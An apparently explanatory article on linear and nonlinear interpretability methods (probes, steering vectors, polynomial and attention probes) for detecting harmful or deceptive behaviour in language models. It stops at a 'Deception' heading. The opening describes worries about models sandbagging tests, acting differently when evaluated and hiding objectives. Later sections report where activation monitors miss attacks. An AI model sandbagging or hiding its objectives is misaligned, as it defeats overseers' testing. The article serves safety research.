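# Nonlinear methods for interpreting neural networks in AI safety research

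## What is the difference between linear and nonlinear ways of reading a network?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, consists of billions of numbers. An automatic training process adjusts these numbers, and no engineer writes down the procedure the model follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several aims for the field, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and changing the mechanisms that produce unwanted behaviour. Most methods for doing either are linear, meaning that they treat a concept as a straight direction among the model's internal numbers. Nonlinear methods drop this assumption, though they differ in which part of it they drop.

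Safety researchers mostly look for a few behaviours. A model may deceive, giving an answer that conflicts with information it carries internally. It may refuse a request, or fail to refuse one that it should. It may have a hidden objective, a goal acquired in training that it does not disclose. It may also act differently in tests than in ordinary use, which makes tests for the other behaviours less reliable. A model has *evaluation awareness* when it represents internally that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) worry that such a model could underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or look well behaved until its release. Asking the model whether it is being tested does not help much, because the question itself suggests a test,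 so researchers have reason to examine the model's internals instead.

Researchers also need to check the methods they use to look inside a model, and for that they want cases where they already know the right answer. A *model organism* is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a secret goal. (Biologists use the term for species like the fruit fly, which they study in place of others.) If a method misses a planted flaw, there is little reason to trust it on a model whose flaws are unknown. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose unprompted.

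### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which carries information from earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector, and an MLP layer, a small neural network that works on each token's vector separately. After the last block, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

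Each layer reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result to the vector instead of replacing it. So at any depth the vector is the sum of the original lookup and everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers influence one another.

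Suppose the vectors had two entries. The lookup gives (1, 0), an attention layer adds (0, 2), and an MLP layer adds (0.5, −1). The residual stream now holds the sum, (1.5, 1). In real models the vector has from hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of text. Here it will usually be the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, written h.

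### Linear probes and steering vectors

A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and compares it with a threshold:

score = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight per entry, w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and b sets the threshold. A score above zero counts as "yes". Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached such classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, because they take readings at many places without changing the network.

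To build a probe for refusal, a researcher collects activations from prompts that the model refuses and from prompts that it answers. Suppose the refused prompts give (2, 1) and (4, 3), with mean (3, 2), and the answered ones give (1, 2) and (1, 4), with mean (1, 3). The simplest choice of w is the difference of the means, (2, −1). Setting b = −1.5 puts the threshold halfway between the means. The activation from the earlier example, (1.5, 1), scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the probe predicts a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues also used a difference of means to build their test-detecting probes. A researcher can instead fit w and b by optimisation. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

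A *steering vector* uses the same kind of direction to change the model's behaviour. During a run, the researcher replaces h with

h + αv

where v is a fixed vector and α a number that sets the strength of the push. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the usual recipe for v, again a difference between two group means. In the example v = (2, −1), and pushing away from refusal with α = −0.5 moves (1.5, 1) to (0.5, 1.5). The probe's score drops from 0.5 to −2. Whether the model then goes on to answer the request is another matter, because every later layer still has to process the altered vector.

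In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered a model using only two one-word prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each prompt and took the difference between the activations at one layer. They then multiplied this difference by a coefficient, added it to the residual stream while the model processed an unrelated prompt, and let the remaining layers run as normal.

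### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should a concept have a direction at all? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the claim that it does under the name *linear representation hypothesis*. On their account each feature, roughly a property of the input to which the network responds, has its own direction W, and an activation is a sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

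in which each x gives the strength of one feature. The idea goes back to word vectors, where researchers found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It does not imply that the route from text to feature is simple; Elhage and colleagues take that route to be almost certainly nonlinear. Nor does it limit a model to one feature per dimension. If only a few features are active at once, a network can pack in far more of them along directions that are almost perpendicular, at the price of some interference between them. This packing is called superposition.

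Their argument for expecting such a code starts from how networks are built. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a neuron needs only one step to detect a feature that lies along a direction, while a feature in a curved code would take several layers to decode.

Practical advantages probably did as much to make linear methods the default. A probe needs only one multiplication per entry on numbers the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how this led developers to turn probes from diagnostic tools into monitors that check text without running a second language model over it. Linear methods also need little data and often work, for concepts as different as sentiment, refusal and truthfulness. The blog Astral Codex Ten introduces the linear probe as "the dumbest possible technique" but later calls it a workhorse.

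In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that many invoke the hypothesis to justify a linear tool without testing it. They also separate a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one can't be refuted because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name its model, layer, feature and data. They also ask researchers to distinguish between whether information is present in an activation and whether the model uses it. A probe can only show that the information is present. Showing that the model uses it requires an *intervention*, in which a researcher changes the activation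 during a run and watches the output.

### Three places where linearity can fail

Much of the confusion about "linear" comes from failing to distinguish three assumptions, which concern how the network stores a concept, how a tool reads it out, and how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Small two-dimensional examples are enough to show how they differ.

Suppose a network stores the four seasons on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). This storage is nonlinear because "season" is a position on a curve, which researchers call a *feature manifold*, and no single direction measures it. A fixed steering vector for "one season later" therefore fails. The step from spring to summer is (−1, 1), but adding that to summer gives (−1, 2) instead of autumn's (−1, 0). Linear readout still works for any one season. For example, a probe with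 w = (0, 1) and b = −0.5 gives summer a positive score and the other three negative scores. The computation can also be linear, because a quarter-turn of the plane is a linear operation that takes every season to the next.

Not everyone would call the circle a failure of the hypothesis. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that linearity depends on whether features add together and scale with intensity, and that a feature with several dimensions can do both. A circle could then count as linear even though a single direction cannot describe it.

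A linear probe can fail even when the model represents each relevant fact linearly. Suppose the first entry of an activation, x, is 1 if the model represents a statement as true and 0 if it represents it as false. The second entry, y, is 1 if the model's reply affirms the statement and 0 if the reply denies it. A lie is a mismatch, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and an honest reply is a match, (1, 1) or (0, 0). These four points are the corners of a square with the lies at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the lies from the honest replies, and no linear probe can detect lying here. A nonlinear probe can do so by computing x + y − 2xy, which equals 1 for both kinds of lie and 0 for both kinds of honest reply.

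This network arguably stores the ingredients of lying rather than lying itself, but the gap between storage and readout does not depend on composite concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the gap appears even when every feature has its own direction. If twice as many features are active at once, a layer needs roughly twice as many neurons for a reader that may use any method to recover all the features, and roughly four times as many for a reader restricted to weighted sums. Adding a threshold to the weighted sum barely helps.

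A network can store features linearly, and let each be read out linearly, but still compute with them nonlinearly. Suppose one direction represents "the request mentions a poison" and another represents "the request asks how to hurt someone", with strengths x and y. A neuron in the next layer computes max(0, x + y − 1), so it fires only when both features are present. Using a steering vector to raise x from 0 to 1 has no effect on the neuron when y is 0, but raises its output from 0 to 1 when y is 1. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes the same point about transformers in general. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, but that output depends nonlinearly on what the layer reads, so the additive architecture doesn't guarantee that an added vector will have a predictable effect on later layers.

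### Which assumption each method drops

The most widely used tool beyond probes and steering vectors is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't have to specify the concepts in advance. They train the SAE to reproduce activations from as few directions as possible, then look at which texts activate each direction and name it. The design assumes both linear storage and linear readout, as Garg and colleagues point out.

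The nonlinear methods depart from this picture at different points.

| Method | What it does | Linear assumption it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe | Scores an activation with a polynomial or a small neural network | Readout |
| Nonlinear edit | Moves an activation in a way that depends on where it starts | Storage: one fixed vector no longer has to suit every case |
| Transcoder | Imitates what a layer computes with a sparser, more readable network | Computation; features remain directions |
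| Attribution graph | Charts which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt | Computation, when it relies on transcoders |
| Activation oracle or natural language autoencoder | Uses a language model to put an activation into words | Readout, with no commitment about storage |
| Nonlinear alignment map | Translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm | Storage and readout |

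A nonlinear probe is the smallest change from a linear method. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), for example, replaces the linear probe's weighted sum with a small neural network and leaves the monitored model unchanged.

Even that small change can let the probe compute something the network does not. Lee and colleagues cite a study of grammar by Hewitt and Manning (2019), which kept its probe linear so that the probe could not learn to parse sentences by itself. In the lying example, the successful probe multiplies x by y, which the network may never do. The probe would then detect lies accurately without providing evidence that the network has a concept of lying.

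## Is there anything inside a language model that linear methods miss?

Suppose a network uses a single axis for two unrelated features, and four activations lie on it at −2, −1, 1 and 2. The sign encodes feature A, so A is present at 1 and 2. The magnitude encodes feature B, so B is present at −2 and 2. A linear probe on this axis applies one threshold and labels everything on one side of it as present. A threshold at zero classifies A perfectly, but no threshold classifies more than three of the four points correctly for B, because the two points where B is present are at opposite ends. A probe that squares the values first gets 4, 1, 1 and 4, and a threshold of 2.5 then classifies all four correctly for B.

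Steering has the same problem. The points with B and the points without it both average to 0, so the usual steering vector, the difference of means, is zero. Choosing a vector by hand doesn't help. For example, adding 1 moves 1 to 2, which switches B on, but it also moves −2 to −1, which switches B off.

A published puzzle for newcomers to AI safety contains a small text classifier with a feature that linear probes miss. The classifier detects eight properties of a sentence, such as whether it mentions food or a country. At one hidden layer, linear probes detect seven of the properties almost perfectly but do no better than chance on "country", which a small neural network detects almost perfectly. The classifier stores "country" on the same axis as "food". The sign of a sentence's position on that axis indicates whether it mentions food, and a position close to zero indicates that it mentions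 a country, so squaring the position is enough to identify countries. Because puzzles are built to have something to find, the example shows only that a network can hold such a code. It doesn't show whether networks in general, or language models in particular, learn one without being made to.

### Codes that use size

Some small networks learn nonlinear representations without being designed to. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and stores everything it has read in a single vector. The networks learned to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. Networks of every size tested repeated between 95% and 100% of sequences exactly.

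The researchers tested how the networks stored a sequence by editing the vector and checking whether the network then repeated the sequence with only the intended change. Their linear edit assumed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace, which they found by training. A second version did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both edits worked on large networks and failed on the smallest.

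The clue to what the smallest networks were doing came from their gates, which set how much of each new token enters the vector. The gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each token went in at a smaller scale than the one before. If the scale fell tenfold each time, the sequence a, b, c would become

a + 0.1b + 0.01c

The network stores a sequence as a sum of token vectors. A token's vector has the same direction at every position and only its magnitude encodes the position, so no direction or subspace represents the second position. The network outputs the token that dominates the sum, receives that token back as its next input, and subtracts it, which leaves a sum dominated by the second token. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

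They then built an edit that scales each change according to its position. The table gives the share of edits that worked, by the number of entries in the network's vector.

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

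The last row of the table doesn't prove that a network uses the code that the scaled edit assumes. The edit also works on the largest networks, shown on the right-hand side, even though they have a separate subspace for each position. The evidence that the small networks use this code comes from the failure of the linear edits on them, together with the gates.

An ordinary nonlinear probe would not have found the code either. On the 64-entry networks, a small neural network trained to predict the whole sequence at once failed, as did a linear probe. Only probes that decoded and removed one token at a time succeeded.

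It is unclear how far this extends to language models. A linear code for this task needs nearly 300 distinguishable directions, while an onion code needs only 30, which helps to explain why the smallest networks learned the onion code. Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models also have limited space for the many features they must represent. But they did not look for onion codes in transformers, and an onion code can only be read in order, which limits its uses.

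### Days and months on a circle

In actual language models, most of the evidence concerns curves. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders and looked for groups that traced out shapes that no rotation could split into independent features or into features that never occur together. In both models, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and so did the months. They found few other interpretable shapes, and could not tell whether few exist or their method was too weak to find them.

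To test whether models use the circle that represents the days of the week in their activations, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the activation at the word "Monday", they moved the point on the circle to another day's position. They replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all the prompts, so that it held no other information about Monday. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so the models evidently read the day from the circle. Having a circle isn't enough to do the calculation, however, since GPT-2 has one too and solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

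Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by turning around a circle. Asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The addition happens at layer 18, at the last token of the question, and no calendar circle for the answer appears there until about layer 22. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from a month question into a plain sum, the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never output a month. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

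This addition does involve circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. The two studies are compatible, since Engels and colleagues changed which day the model took in, and Feucht and colleagues followed what happened to it afterwards. Still, inferring the algorithm from the shape would have been a mistake.

It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is really a curve. In his note for Anthropic, Chris Olah proposed testing whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would suggest that the space between the days is meaningful. Engels and colleagues had seen a shift of this kind, with "very early on Monday" leaning towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found it small. Clock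 times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.

They also tested whether the model uses the shift. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When they moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the model's output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shifted all seven days together without filling the gaps between them.

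So the weekdays look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues caution that there are only seven weekdays to represent, and that a concept like colour may behave differently. Separate states are easier for linear methods to handle, because each day can have its own direction. But because the states form a circle, no single "one day later" vector works for every day, just as no single "one season later" vector worked for every season.

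### Counting characters on a curve

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model has to count the characters in the current line and work out whether the next word fits within the width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another in only those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where a line break came next.

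A linear probe nevertheless reads the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. A linear probe can be accurate even when the representation is curved. For example, if a model's activations lie on a helix with points (cos t, sin t, t), the third coordinate is t itself, so a linear probe can read t without error. But a steering vector that adds 1 to the third coordinate leaves the other two unchanged, which moves the activation off the helix to a point the model never produces by itself. An accurate linear probe is therefore not evidence that the model represents the quantity along a straight line, and it doesn't guarantee that pushing along the probe's direction will change the quantity cleanly.

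The model also uses the curve. Attention layers compare two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. If the count and the line width each lay on a straight line, this sum would grow with both but would not peak when the two are close. With curves, an attention head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the sum peak as the end of the line approaches. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate the characters left more precisely than any one of them could. The probe alone shows that the model counts, but not how it uses the count.

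The last step is linear again. The model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, that boundary scores 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A sparse autoencoder can capture the curve in pieces. Gurnee and colleagues used a related dictionary method, which divided the curve among ten features, each active over its own range of counts. They consider this description valid but fragmented, and call the added work of putting the pieces back together a "complexity tax". That work may be harder for anyone who relies on automatic labels. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on openly available models, found features with similar hill-shaped responses, but their automatically generated labels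 often missed their role in counting.

### What counts as linear

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can accept nearly all of this, because a circle lies in a plane and the counting curve lies in a six-dimensional linear subspace. Engels and colleagues agree in a footnote that their circles are linear in this sense, and they added the word "One-Dimensionally" to a later version of their title.

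Under Olah's definition, features need only add together and scale with intensity, so each point on a circle has its own ray from the centre, with the same meaning along its whole length. The weekdays even seem to scale with intensity. When Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that were equally ambiguous between two days, the activations stayed near one day's ray and moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre, rather than moving to a point between the days.

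This broader definition still rules out codes based on size. In the example at the start, doubling 1 gives 2, which should mean more of A but also switches B on. In an onion, shrinking a token's vector moves the token later in the sequence instead of representing it more weakly. Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be linear even in his sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for many questions. Csordás and colleagues quote this passage to explain why their counterexample matters.

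However, broadening the definition of "feature" weakens the hypothesis. In the discussion under the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author remarks that a vaguer definition could rescue the hypothesis, and calls this a common move. A hypothesis that allows every curve in a low-dimensional subspace is also less useful in practice. It no longer implies that one probe direction captures a concept or that one fixed vector can change it, which is what made linear tools attractive.

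The circles and the counting curve are therefore still evidence against the narrower claim that each concept has one direction. The only codes here that are nonlinear under both definitions come from a puzzle classifier and small recurrent networks. The studies covered countries, weekdays, months, character counts and random tokens, and none found a curved or size-based code for deception, hidden objectives or evaluation awareness.

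### Why steering vectors fail on some behaviours

Steering is closer to the behaviours that safety researchers care about, and linear steering often fails. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found that success depended mostly on the behaviour being steered, as represented by the dataset, and much less on the model. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt stopped a vector from working.

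Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this unreliability in the model's activations. The thesis covers 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat, each with its own set of questions about an assistant's conduct or personality. For each behaviour, Braun ran the model on 250 questions twice, once with an answer that showed the behaviour and once with an answer that did not. The steering vector was the average difference between the paired activations. Adding it made the behaviour less likely on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

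Steering worked better for behaviours where the individual differences pointed the same way as their average, and where the two groups of activations overlapped little along the line between their means. The example with two features on one axis would meet neither condition. Switching B on moves −1 to −2 and 1 to 2, so the two differences point in opposite directions and cancel.

Braun concludes that the unreliable behaviours often have nonlinear representations. The data support only the weaker claim that no single direction fits those examples well. A set of questions that mixes several distinct behaviours, each with its own direction, would give the same result, and so might a behaviour that the model hardly represents. Poor wording is a less likely explanation, because the vectors Braun built from seven types of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, even though some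 of them were almost perpendicular to one another.

Braun also found that standard linear classifiers separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even for the least steerable behaviours. This is not evidence for or against linearity. It does not show that the difference of means missed a good direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that trained the classifiers. Each activation in this model has 4,096 entries, and with more entries than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the groups, even if the labels are random.

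Steering can also fail when concepts are represented linearly. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examines emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. It compares the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The anger direction from half the speakers had a similarity of 0.65 with anger from the other half, and 0.60 with surprise. Happiness was just as hard to tell from surprise. For sadness, the similarity between the two halves was 0.58 higher than its similarity to any other emotion. This margin separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. A vector for anger that is nearly a vector for surprise will not reliably produce anger, so the failure can be explained without assuming that the representation is curved.

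*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers another explanation, that a concept may be present at a layer but not aligned with the model's output. Billa applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and measured how often the correct next word ranked first. Across 24 carefully matched binary concepts in five models, a concept's highest score at any layer predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering towards a continent, which had a peak score of 0.70, raised the probability of the target word by 0.77. Concepts involving odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering had little effect on them. The matching matters because Billa found no significant correlation across a handful of dissimilar tasks.

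The same study reports large gaps between the logit lens and a trained neural network. On questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B, the lens found the answer 28% of the time and the trained network 100% of the time. Billa treats such gaps as a sign of nonlinear encoding. However, the lens is one fixed linear map and, as Billa acknowledges, it does not measure whether another linear map would do better. A concept could be encoded linearly, along a direction that the output step reads only after later layers have rotated it. The answers in these tests were all single words, which are quite different from a behaviour like deception.

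Refusal is the one safety concept for which Billa gives a figure, and the figure favours the linear view. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, refused and answered requests had a separability of 0.988 along one direction at the middle layer, and ordinary steering worked there. Anyone who cites plots as evidence that refusal is nonlinear would have to explain why one direction works so well. Nonlinear edits are an obvious thing to try on behaviours that resist steering, but they will help only if the cause is curvature in the model's representations. If a dataset mixes several behaviours, or the model barely represents the one in question, a nonlinear edit has no better target than a linear one.

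## Do nonlinear probes detect harmful or deceptive behaviour better?

In most published comparisons, nonlinear probes detect harmful requests and deception somewhat better than linear ones, often by a percentage point or less. Probes tend to improve more when they read more of the text or train on more suitable examples. Because the probes that read more text are usually also nonlinear, it is easy to credit nonlinearity for gains that come from the extra text.

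### Polynomial probes

The simplest nonlinear probe adds products of pairs of entries to the linear probe's weighted sum:

score = b + w·h + Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ

Here W holds a weight for each pair of entries. A probe of this form is called quadratic. One example is x + y − 2xy, the formula that detected lying in the earlier example. *WAQS* (2026) derives when such a probe is needed. Suppose the activations with a concept and those without it each form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. A flat boundary separates the two clouds as well as any boundary can if they have the same shape and size, but if they differ in shape or size, the best boundary is quadratic. Feature B in the example of two features on one axis is an extreme case, because the points with B and those without it differ only in their spread.

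A full quadratic probe is difficult to train because it has so many weights. It needs one for each distinct pair of activation entries, including each entry paired with itself, which makes d(d + 1)/2 for an activation with d entries. At a width of 4,096, that is about 8.4 million weights, while a linear probe has 4,097 parameters in total. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), training a full quadratic probe took 44 minutes at a width of only 512 and exceeded the researchers' computing budget at 768. The task was to tell singular from plural, and a linear probe did at least as well on every model.

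Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid the full table of weights by building the quadratic term from a fixed number of squares, R:

λ₁(u₁·h)² + … + λ_R(u_R·h)²

Each u is a learned direction and each λ a learned weight. In the lying example, a single square with u = (1, −1) and λ = 1 is enough, because (x − y)² equals x + y − 2xy at all four points. With R = 64 and a width of 4,096, the directions contain 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers. Adding the 64 λs gives about 262,000 parameters, 3% as many as the full quadratic term, but the probe can only combine entries through those 64 directions.

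The same trick works for higher powers. A *truncated polynomial classifier* with terms up to the power n computes

score = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to n, r runs from 1 to R, and each power has its own directions. Every extra power adds another 262,000 parameters. A full cubic term would need more than 11 billion.

Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial's terms one at a time. They start with an ordinary linear probe and freeze it, then train the quadratic term so that the sum of the two classifies the training prompts as well as possible. They freeze that term before training the cubic one, and continue up to the fifth power. As a result, every partial sum is a working probe. When they trained all the terms together, the full polynomial worked but its partial sums were unreliable.

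Because each partial sum is usable as a classifier, the probe can stop early on clear cases. After each term, it converts its score into a probability that the prompt is harmful, and stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.1 and 0.9. If the linear probe gives a prompt a probability of 0.97, the classifier stops there. If it gives 0.6, the classifier adds the quadratic term, and stops if that raises the probability to 0.93. With suitable cut-offs, this procedure often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe.

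### How much the extra terms add

Oldfield and colleagues tested their classifier on WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to get past safeguards. It has about 86,800 prompts for training and 1,700 for testing. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and trained every probe on the averages. The neural networks had about as many parameters as the polynomials. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. A perfect score is 100.

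| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Low-rank quadratic | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial up to fifth power | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The fifth-degree polynomial beats the linear probe on all four models, by 0.04 to 1.35 points. It also beats the neural network on all four, by at most 0.71 points.

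Even these gains depend on the layer. The researchers tried only two layers per model for the table. In a wider search of Llama 3.2 3B, both the linear probe and the polynomial did best on validation data at layer 12, which the table had not covered. At that layer, the linear probe scored 84.62 on the test prompts and the polynomial scored 84.78. Moving the linear probe to a better layer improved its score slightly more than the four extra terms had.

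The polynomials also fit the training collection better than they transfer to other data. On Qwen3, the polynomial beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on validation prompts, which came from the same collection as the training prompts, but by only 0.04 points on the separate test set.

Gains on particular kinds of harm may be larger than the average gain. At one layer of Gemma 3, the full polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. A developer who cares mainly about one of these categories might reasonably want the polynomial's extra terms.

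Oldfield and colleagues also present the polynomial as easier to interpret than a neural network, since anyone can calculate how much each pair of entries added to the score. These contributions are exact, but they are hard to use because they are spread over millions of pairs. When a prompt requested instructions to make a nuclear bomb, the score up to the quadratic term was 18.11, and the pairs that contributed most added only 0.005 each. The researchers acknowledge that people can't readily make sense of these combinations.

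### Neural networks and probes that choose tokens

A small neural network doesn't restrict the probe to powers and products. With one hidden layer, its score is

score = v·max(0, Ah + c) + b

The matrix A computes several weighted sums of the activation, the maximum sets negative results to zero, and v combines what is left. With 256 hidden units and a width of 4,096, such a probe has about 1.05 million parameters. Training it is not a convex problem, so different random starting points lead to different probes. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the probe that did best on validation data.

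The formulas so far take a single activation, but a prompt has one for every token, and something has to combine them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual options. A probe can average over all tokens, use only the last token, take the highest score of any token, or take the highest average over a short window of neighbouring tokens. An attention probe learns how to weight the tokens instead:

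score = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ)

The vector v determines what each token contributes, and q determines how much that contribution counts. The score is a nonlinear function of the activations because the weights depend on the activations, even though each v·hⱼ is linear. Most attention probes add up several of these scores, each with its own q and v. The Gemini probes also pass every activation through a small neural network first.

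How a probe combines token scores matters most in long prompts. Suppose a probe gives a score of 4 to each of ten tokens that describe a cyberattack and −1 to every other token. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is −0.95, and the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score gives 4 in both cases, but then a single harmless token that happens to score 4 also gets a prompt flagged. Averaging over windows of ten tokens is a compromise, because the attack still scores 4, while a stray token among nine that score −1 gives its window an average of only −0.5.

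The Gemini researchers ran into this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on about 3,200 prompts, almost all short single messages, and tested on long prompts made by inserting a request into computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last column below gives an overall error rate across nine kinds of prompt, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

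| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

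The ordinary attention probe missed nearly as many long attacks as the averaged linear probe, so a more flexible probe was not enough by itself. A linear probe that took the highest moving average found over 98% of them, so the linear scores must have contained enough information to detect them. However, this probe also flagged far too many harmless prompts. The windowed attention probe missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts, even though its training data contained no long prompts. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

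The linear probes in this comparison may be weaker than they need to be. The researchers also tested their designs on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, using AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their attention probe had a median of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for their own linear probe and 0.95 for a standard logistic regression, which is also linear. Measured against logistic regression instead of their own linear probe, the benefit of attention falls from 0.17 to about 0.03. They attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings that suited much larger probes. If the same settings held back the linear probes for Gemini, the table exaggerates the advantage of the other designs.

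### Deception

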